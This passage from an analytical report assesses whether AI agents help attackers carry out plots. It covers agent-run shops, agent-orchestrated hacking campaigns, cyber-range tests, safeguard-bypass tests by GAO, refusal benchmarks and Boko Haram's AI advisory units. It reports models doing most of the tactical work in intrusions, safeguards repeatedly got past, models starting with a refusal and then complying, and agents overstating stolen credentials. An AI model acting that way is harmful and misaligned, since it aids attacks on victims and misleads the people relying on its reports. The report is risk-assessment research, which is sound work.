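None of these experiments required secrecy. Andon Labs signed the leases, opened the accounts and appeared as the legal employer. According to its statements to Sherwood News, Luna depends on outside companies for payments, checkout and payroll, and on Andon Labs' own systems. The experiments therefore show that an agent can use a legal identity and a good reputation, but not that it can operate without them. A plotter has to attach a real name to the agent's purchases or accept that many ordinary businesses will not deal with the agent.

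Willing suppliers are just as important. A wholesaler wants a new café's business and has no reason to care if it orders too many napkins. Someone selling dangerous goods has reasons to ask questions and might call the police about a strange order. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with all its money, avoided legitimate suppliers. Mistakes like those the café displayed on a shelf as a joke would be much more serious in a plot, where one shop employee's suspicion can start an investigation, as it did in the Fort Dix case.

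Secrecy also removes much of the help that kept these businesses running. The baristas could correct Mona because they knew they were running a café and could see that it had no stove. Anthropic's staff could stop the onion contract because they knew what the agent was trying to do. A helper has to know the purpose of an errand to notice that it makes no sense, but a covert group that explains the purpose, unlike a lawful business, risks being reported to the police.

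Luna hired by attracting more than 100 strangers and talking to about 20 of them, which would be especially dangerous for a plotter. Jensen and colleagues found that plotters who try to recruit others have much lower odds of success. An agent could approach people faster than a person could, but each extra approach is another chance of reaching an informant.

Supervising a distant operative in secret would also be harder, because the agent would have only messages to rely on. Luna had security cameras, staff who reported to it openly and an employment contract to enforce, and it still let months of lateness pass.

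Some of the limits come from the models' training and may not apply to every model. The agent in the *Fortune* test refused requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter authorising an order. In the test of 15 start-ups, Claude Fable 5.2 would not enter a false birth date on a form, but Gemini 4 Neon did so twice. Neon also completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. Models that refuse less can therefore do more on their own, so tests of cautious models may understate what agents can do.

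In other respects, a plot is easier to run than a shop. It does not have to attract customers, compete on price or stay open for years, which are the tasks the agents most clearly failed at. Many of its errands may also be ordinary. Two of the September 2001 hijackers found it hard to rent an apartment, for example, and a request for help with that looks the same whoever makes it. The experiments' results apply best to these errands, because nothing about the errand itself makes the other party wary.

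They also apply better to some organisations than to others. A criminal group that already owns a lawful business has a company, premises, bank accounts and suppliers, as Andon Labs' agents did. An agent could take over much of that group's routine administration, with roughly the same successes and mistakes as in San Francisco and Stockholm. But such a group can usually hire a bookkeeper, so the agent would mostly save it wages. A lone plotter has nobody to do this work and would gain most from an agent, but is least able to provide the business, accounts and suppliers it needs.

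After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic raised the possibility that people with harmful aims could use agents to earn money for their activities. That would be attractive because a real business doesn't need to hide what it sells. But the agent would have to make a profit after paying for its own computing, and so far agents have rarely managed that outside vending machines.

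## How far can agents run crimes that take place online?

In several hacking campaigns since 2025, AI agents did most of the work while one person or a small team chose the targets and checked progress. Almost all the logistics of online crime are digital, so a hacker doesn't have to order stock or rent premises, and needs far fewer people than a shop does. This avoids most of the problems that the agents had in San Francisco and Stockholm.

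### Two campaigns from 2025

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which attackers used its model Claude both to advise on attacks and to carry them out. The first was an extortion operation, which it identified in June. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which compares the two cases, reports that the extortion attackers already had a way into their victims' networks and that people directed the agent throughout.

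The second was an espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets, and a coordinating program divided each operation into small jobs for copies of the agent, which worked on several targets at once. The agents looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from searching to breaking in, and later decided what to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

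The agents also documented their progress at every stage, so that an operator could resume work after an interruption or hand it to someone else. The surrounding software kept track of each operation, which probably prevented the kind of memory lapses Mona had at the Stockholm café.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If so, the same people could in principle handle five to ten times as much work as without agents. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism among security specialists. Anthropic based the estimate partly on the speed of the requests, which reached several per second. That is faster than a person can type, so it is good evidence of automation. But the percentage depends on how the work is counted, because deciding whom to attack may matter more than a large number of routine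 checks.

The agents also misreported their results, as agents do in lawful work, overstating what they had found and sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. However, checking is easier here than in most projects because a login either works or fails.

This group was well resourced, and it seems to have passed some of its access to other teams after the first intrusions. The campaign is therefore better evidence that agents can save an organisation labour than that they can replace it.

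### One operator and hundreds of targets

Evidence about people working alone came a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. One criminal used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In most of the operations, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse.

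In autumn 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the Norwegian-led security company NorForge, watched for a couple of weeks as a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of a Reuters investigation. The hacker began the campaign on 25 September, worked alone and left almost the whole job to agents, according to Colliander's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (2026).

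The agents attacked more than 1,200 online shops in four countries. Each successful break-in took about 23 hours and cost about $50 in model use, according to Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the cost of the whole campaign at about $5,000. Together these figures imply that roughly one attempt in 12 succeeded and that each attempt cost about $4. The hacker could afford a failure rate that would make an agent useless to a café because each attempt cost so little.

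The number of break-ins is a poor measure of the harm. The machinery maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held no sensitive data, though companies have reasons to play down a breach. Dupré also reports that another hacker using the same freely available software stole credit card information.

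In November the security company Check Point described a similar division of labour. It had obtained records from criminals' installations of an attack program, which showed the goals they set, the AI models they chose and each step the agents took. In one campaign, the agents produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets, and the attacker sent no instructions after the initial set-up, according to *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026). The operators mostly just checked progress. Many of the agents still made mistakes, and the number of messages doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

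Agents have therefore taken over much of the coordination and nearly all the sustained work in these campaigns. Organising the agents still takes some ability. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that how well attackers organised the AI's work had replaced technical skill as the main difference between high-risk and low-risk attackers. This advantage may not last, because anyone can now download software that does much of the organising.

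Nearly all this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. NorForge and Check Point sell protection against attacks, so frightening stories are good publicity for them. Anthropic's disclosures reveal misuse of its own product, but they also advertise its capabilities, and the company recommends AI for defence. Anthropic can also see only what people do with Claude.

Researchers also mostly write about campaigns that at least partly succeeded. If someone downloads an attack program, can't make it work and gives up, there is no victim and probably nobody writes about it. The published cases also leave out competent attackers who keep their records private. They are good evidence of what one person with agents can do, but not of how often people who try it succeed.

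### A rise in familiar attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their computer systems, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It found that AI agents worked faster and searched more exhaustively than people without such tools, learned from failures at once, and cost little to run at scale. The agency attributed the rise to freely available attack software combined with either cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

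The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents' advantage was persistence. A mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. This comes close to isolating the effect of removing the sustained-work barrier, since the attackers became more dangerous while gaining little new knowledge.

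The rise was recent. In late September, software makers were issuing a record number of security fixes, but nobody had yet observed a matching increase in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The same was true in early November, when the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" to come (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The November finding does not necessarily contradict this, because attacks using AI can rise sharply while the total rises much less if criminals switch to agents for attacks they would have made anyway. Victims may also have become better at recognising attacks by agents.

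### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers also record failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

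AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It modelled the network of a fictional research company, followed many recommended defences and, unlike the earlier ranges, contained no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

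| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

Twelve successes in a row are impressive, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of achieving them. Even that rate would be high for a task this long. The models were also given only the objective, so they had to do original research. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The NCSC's finding that real attacks were unoriginal may therefore reflect the cheap models that criminals were using, rather than a limit on agents in general.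 Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks in October 2026.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to intrusions. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

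The most important difference between the test and a real crime is that the test had no defenders. The agents had no need to avoid detection during the 15 hours, whereas a real company might have cut them off within the first hour. The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable. But it also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports.

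An earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the testing company Irregular, was less alarming. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but not in fully hardened targets. AISI's range may have been less secure than Irregular's hardest targets, or the configuration mistake may have helped the agent. Either way, agents took about eight months to progress from a weakly defended network to one that followed most of the official advice.

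### Why physical schemes are harder for agents

The biggest advantage of online crime is that failure is cheap. The website hacker's costs follow a simple formula:

cost per success = (cost per attempt) / (chance that an attempt succeeds).

At about $4 per attempt and a success rate of one in 12, each success costs about $50. If the agents had succeeded half as often, each success would have cost about $100, which would still have deterred almost no one, so an agent can be unreliable and still be very useful to an online criminal.

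In a physical plot, a failed attempt can end the whole scheme. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that a failed attempt leads to arrest with probability q, and that otherwise the person tries again for as long as it takes. Every story then ends in either success or arrest, and the chance that it ends in success is

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, close to the hacker's rate, and one failure in 1,000 leads to arrest, a person who keeps trying has a 99% chance of succeeding before being arrested. If half of all failures lead to arrest, that chance falls to 15%. The arrest rates are invented, and real attempts are neither unlimited nor independent. But the example shows why the same agent could be enough for a hacker and nearly useless to a plotter. To help the plotter much, the agent would have to raise the chance of success on the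 first attempt.

Another advantage is that computer systems respond to each attempt within seconds, usually in a form that a program can read, whereas suppliers and accomplices seldom give such clear signals. This feedback lets an agent adjust and try again, and catch many of its own mistakes before they spoil later steps.

The tools of a cyberattack are mostly software, which an agent can copy, test and replace. Agents can also retry a failed attack the next day, without having to obtain physical goods or get people and equipment to the same place at the same time, as a physical plot requires.

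Online attackers also don't need other people's consent for most steps, whereas the agents in the shop and the café depended on willing suppliers and staff. Agents that attack 1,200 websites need only find the poorly secured ones. A plotter who needs one particular supplier or accomplice can't switch to another if that one refuses.

These advantages apply to only part of some online crimes. An extortionist's agents may steal the data in an afternoon, but the victim still has to decide to pay, and the criminal has to collect and spend the money without being caught. Those steps depend on people and institutions, much as physical schemes do. Physical schemes also include some online tasks that agents can attempt repeatedly with little risk.

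The distinction also fails when computers control machinery. AISI's earlier ranges included a simulated industrial control system, which the later version of Claude Mythos Preview compromised in three of ten attempts. Someone who could do the same to a real plant might cause physical damage without buying, moving or assembling anything, although the plant's staff and safety equipment could limit the damage.

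## What do tests show about AI help with planning and with hands-on work?

AI helps people write much better plans for an attack, but it has helped them much less with difficult practical work. Researchers test planning by having experts score a written document, and they test execution by checking whether the result works. Tests of execution are rarer because they take months and need a real workplace. Nearly all of these tests used AI as a chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

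### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, each produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned the platforms to one of two scenarios and ran each test only once. One scenario was meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic damage.

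None of the information was new, but GAO was concerned by how quickly the platforms assembled it into plans, which took hours rather than weeks or months. Its four tests did not include a team working without AI, so the time saved is an estimate. GAO also warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who confirmed that the methods would work. One plan included a timetable, but no one had to follow it. GAO concluded that its investigators could have caused grave harm if they had "carried out the plans generated by AI". That condition assumes they could have overcome all the execution barriers.

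All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past these safeguards each time. One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and said that a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, replied that the investigators still got the information they wanted. The four companies say they have improved their products since the tests.

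### Which requests models refuse

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit, tested many more models but made each request only once. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) tested 27 models on almost 2,500 requests based on ways that terrorists use technology. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

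Unlike GAO's tests, this benchmark compared each model's answer with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the pilot run, an AI agent collected that baseline through equivalent web searches, and the testers graded how much each answer added to it. The figures are not a fair average for the products most people use, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and two of those had lost their safety training. Claude was among the safest models.

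The most relevant result for the execution barriers is that models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations. *Guardrails Under Test* suggests that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. Requests for help with organisation may also be harder to recognise as harmful, because much of the work resembles ordinary project management. However, a model's agreement to write a plan for an agent doesn't show that an agent could follow it.

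In October 2026 the same organisation published results for more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Each model received hundreds of requests, so a model could fail for one such answer even if it refused nearly everything else. That is a sensible standard for a safety test, but the failure rate does not measure how much help a typical user would get.

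### Planning trials with a comparison group

Trials that compare people with and without AI are better evidence, because they show what the AI added. Anthropic reported one such trial in its 2025 system card (a report on pre-release testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

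| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The 38-point gap between Opus 4 and the internet alone is large compared with the margins of error, even with such small groups. But every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. A single serious flaw can ruin an otherwise sound project, so a score of 63% does not mean that a plan has a 63% chance of working.

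Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of five or more would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The upper limit was impossible to reach in this trial because the comparison group scored 25%, and even a perfect plan would score only four times as much. Anthropic also had an alternative limit based on raw scores, and judged Opus 4's result close enough to concerning to justify stronger safeguards.

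Earlier models helped much less. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* found that access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' written answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and of students' answers by 0.25. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. The trials used different tasks and scoring, so they do not form a single trend, but the larger gains came with better models.

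Later results from Anthropic are mixed. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, covers a trial in which participants wrote laboratory protocols. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. People using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, so newer models did not always lead to fewer failures. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

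One reason may be that the model evaluated its own ideas poorly. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that it tended to prefer complicated approaches to practical ones and had difficulty telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. A novice has the same difficulty, so a novice using the model could easily choose a plan that looks impressive but cannot work.

Few companies have run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven leading AI developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's own account of its tests. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, says that the tests involving people may have relied on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic asked no third party to verify its conclusions.

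### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on execution comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both the internet and leading chatbots with their safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow, and staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

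The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is very wide. It includes completion rates with AI from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The trial cannot rule out a useful effect. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but the work proved much harder than expected. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

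Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so its estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

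The AI group also submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as the other group because the chatbots often recommended the wrong items. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show a physical technique that is hard to describe.

Active Site handled the logistics for the trial's participants. It supplied the building, the equipment and a stocked inventory, set a timetable of 39 four-hour sessions, and paid people by the hour with a bonus for completing the study. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They had roughly what a perfect logistical assistant could have arranged, yet about 94% still did not finish, so good logistics are not enough, at least for difficult laboratory work.

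This conclusion may not hold for easier work or longer projects. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people in which AI made no measurable difference to some basic laboratory tasks, but both groups did surprisingly well. Active Site's participants were also better at growing cells than the experts had predicted. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, researchers overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Eight weeks of half-days is a short time to learn a trade, and a determined person could continue for longer.

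The trial also used chatbots that are now out of date, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Such attackers can already pay for premises, equipment and trained staff, so this judgement is mainly about expertise and is not evidence that AI can replace an organisation.

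Trials like Active Site's can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. By the time the results appear, the AI companies have usually released better models.

### Agents and laboratory robots

Robots could make manual skill less important if agents can operate them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks in laboratory design and automation. Each task required the agent to use software tools and submit finished work that a program could check.

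All eight models beat the median human expert on all three tasks. The experts were mostly biologists with doctorates, who had up to five hours for each task and averaged between 20% and 33%. They scored low partly because the tasks required a mix of skills, and good biologists can still make programming errors. The agents did best where a published method existed and worst where they had to invent one.

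Liu and colleagues also tried one of the tasks with a real robot. An OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a routine procedure, while a person set up the equipment, told the model where everything was and passed on any error messages. All three attempts succeeded. The model did better than in the simulation, apparently because the real robot's software rejected faulty instructions until the model corrected them, while in the simulation the model did not always check its work. This kind of immediate feedback also helps agents in cyberattacks.

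ABC-Bench is good evidence that agents can do some skilled technical work at a computer. It does not measure procurement, coordination or sustained work, because the researchers had already bought the robot and its supplies, a cooperative assistant was standing beside it, and each task was short. The three tasks also leave out many steps that a real project requires. An agent that can program a robot still needs someone who has a robot and will let the agent use it.

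### Why a good plan is weak evidence of success

Readers can check whether a plan's steps are correct and in a sensible order, but they can't see how its author will react when a delivery is late, a helper drops out or a procedure fails for no obvious reason. Much of the work in a long project is dealing with such problems, and a two-day writing exercise ends before any of them arise.

Anthropic acknowledges that its written trials are imperfect proxies for real situations, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. The last two are among the execution barriers, so even the company's most realistic planning trials leave out much of what agents might change.

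AI also helps less as work moves away from the computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices were four times as accurate with AI on computer-based problems. In Active Site's laboratory study, the best estimate of the gain was 1.4 times, and there may have been no gain at all. The studies used different tasks and models, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. But Chan and colleagues also concluded, from a wider review of the evidence, that AI helps mainly with digital work.

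The gap may be smaller for simple attacks. Nearly all the controlled trials concern biology, where practical work is unusually difficult. Less can go wrong in a simple attack, so a sound plan is better evidence that someone could carry it out. But such a plan is also easier to write without AI.

### Could faster planning keep plotters going?

Planning help could matter even if it doesn't supply a missing skill. Someone who might lose interest during weeks of confusing research may take the next step if they have a clear plan by the evening. *Guardrails Under Test* makes a related argument about people who radicalise on their own. It argues against looking for one decisive piece of information, because a chatbot can also correct a misunderstanding, overcome a hesitation or make the person feel that someone takes the project seriously. These small effects, it argues, add up over a long conversation.

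Terrorism data can't settle whether AI makes a daunting job easier to begin, because plots that people abandon early almost never enter the record. Active Site's trial offers some indirect evidence that it does, since people with AI were more likely to start the tasks and got further through them.

Other results from the same trial count against the idea. Thirteen of the 77 people with AI dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 12 of the 76 without it. The two groups also reported similar levels of frustration and effort. Between the second week and the eighth, confidence in AI fell among those using it and rose among those who weren't. This is a weak test of persistence because everyone was paid to attend, but AI did not noticeably make the work more bearable.

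Any effect also depends on how much of a plot is planning. Saving a few weeks of research would leave most of the work still to do in a plot that lasts a year or two, but it could matter more in one that takes only weeks. People who would have given up without faster planning may also be less committed than other plotters, and so more likely to stop at a later obstacle. But if AI leads many more people to start, some of them will probably finish.

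### A trial of agents over several months

In a March 2026 letter to GAO, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asserted that agents allow terrorist efforts to "persist, scale, and adjust in real time with minimal human oversight". None of the tests described here measured that. GAO's test went no further than the plan, Active Site provided the logistics itself, and the ABC-Bench tasks were short technical jobs. The AI-run shops and cafés lasted for months, but they weren't compared with similar businesses without an agent.

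Researchers could fill this gap by testing people on a harmless project. They could ask several hundred people who have never run an event to organise a small festival, each with the same budget and a fixed date. They would randomly assign each person to work without AI, with a chatbot, or with an agent that had email, a browser and a payment card. The difference in results between the chatbot and agent groups would show how much it helps to have software do the work as well as explain it.

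The trial would have to leave the execution barriers in place. Participants would find their own suppliers, set their own timetable and be free to quit, and researchers would not pay them by the hour. The researchers could count the festivals that took place and record how far each person got, how many hours they worked, which of the agent's mistakes they had to repair and why any of them gave up. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend that biology studies use separate measures for finding information, planning, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure.

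The project would also have to be the right difficulty. If 20% of people finish without AI and an agent doubles this to 40%, a trial would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. If only 6% finish without AI, as in Active Site's laboratory, detecting a doubling would take about 360 people in each group. Researchers could run a pilot to avoid choosing a project that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone finishes.

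Such a trial would avoid the legal risks of weapons research, so researchers could publish the whole method and others could repeat it whenever agents improved substantially. It could not reproduce the fear of arrest, suspicious suppliers or the need to hide the project's purpose from helpers, so the result would probably be an upper limit on how much the same agent could help a plotter with a physical scheme of similar complexity. If agents made little difference even to a festival, there would be less reason to expect them to make a plot succeed. A large difference would show that agents can overcome the ordinary barriers to carrying out a plan, leaving secrecy and practical skill as the main obstacles.

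## What have attackers used AI for so far?

Terrorists and other violent attackers have used AI mainly for advice. In the publicly documented cases, people asked a chatbot about weapons, tactics or plans, then did the buying, organising and fighting themselves. Nobody has measured how much the advice improved their chances of success. None of the main studies documents a violent plot in which an AI agent did the work, although hackers have used agents this way since 2025.

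### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed field evidence comes from north-east Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people and published the study in July 2026. They came from both main factions: the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and its rival, JAS. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the death toll of the whole conflict at about 43,000, so the group was extremely dangerous long before it had AI.

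Both factions set up specialist AI units of five to 20 people each behind the front line. The units put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and taught commanders to use the tools. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent their questions to a commander or the AI unit and received answers back.

Leaders gave access only to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Shapiro's work on covert groups would predict this, since leaders of such groups want control over what members do. A unit with its own staff, devices and accounts also keeps its skills when one member dies or defects.

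The Islamic State provided much of the training. From about 2023 its operatives taught selected ISWAP commanders in person and online, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes leaders gathering to watch a demonstration on a projector. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached the Islamic State's other affiliates. The inference is reasonable given how the organisation shares its skills, but the interviews covered only Boko Haram.

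Former members said they used AI at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, it helped them identify captured military equipment, fix faulty weapons and improve explosives. During the fighting, they asked it how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. The help with weapons was knowledge that people then applied, while the tactical advice and reviews were planning. Some of the advice was about coordination, such as how to use several small units together, but commanders still gave the orders.

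ASIS International also lists logistics among the uses, and this is the part of the study most relevant to the execution barriers. Here too, the AI only advised. In the published accounts, no AI system ordered supplies, paid anyone or sent instructions to fighters. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes AI shifting from a propaganda tool to an operational adviser, which fits the evidence well. Small Wars Journal overstates the change when it concludes that terrorist groups are automating their planning and decisions, since people asked the questions, judged the answers and decided what to do.

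Using AI created some logistical work. Somebody had to get the laptops, open accounts on several platforms, keep up the payments and stay in touch with helpers outside Nigeria. A large group can spare people for this. A lone attacker needs only a phone and a free account, but has no trainer to ask when a model refuses or gives a poor answer.

### How much the advice helped

The former members were enthusiastic about AI. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Others described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One recalled that the group had once sent 200 fighters into battle and lost 60, and had since learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

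However, the study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. ASIS International quotes a passage that sounds stronger, in which several AI-assisted improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have. But even if the group needed all of those improvements, it might have made some of them without AI.

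The group could plausibly have improved for other reasons. Commanders who lose 60 of 200 men learn something about large assaults even without AI. The Islamic State trainers who arrived with the laptops may also have passed on their own experience, and groups that fight constantly tend to get better at it. Separating AI's contribution would require a comparison with similar units that had no access to AI, and no such comparison exists.

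The interviews in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, but most of the AI use they cover dates from 2024, so faulty memory is another possible source of error. People who have left an armed group may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down what it could do. But members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, described similar practices, so they are unlikely to have invented them. The factions also kept people, devices and money committed to AI, so their leaders evidently thought it was worth having.

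ISWAP used AI to help it copy a motorcycle jump from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. An explanation of a stunt does not give anyone the skill to perform it, and Kenney found the same gap between technical knowledge and practical skill among earlier militants. A large insurgency can lose 18 people in training and carry on, but a loss like that would destroy a small cell.

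The study also concerns chatbots from 2024, which were far weaker than today's. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, and Juelich did not test whether Boko Haram's ways of getting round them would still work. The study is therefore strong evidence that an organised group wanted AI and used it regularly, moderate evidence that the advice was useful, and almost no evidence about what the group could do with a modern agent.

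### Plots in Europe and North America

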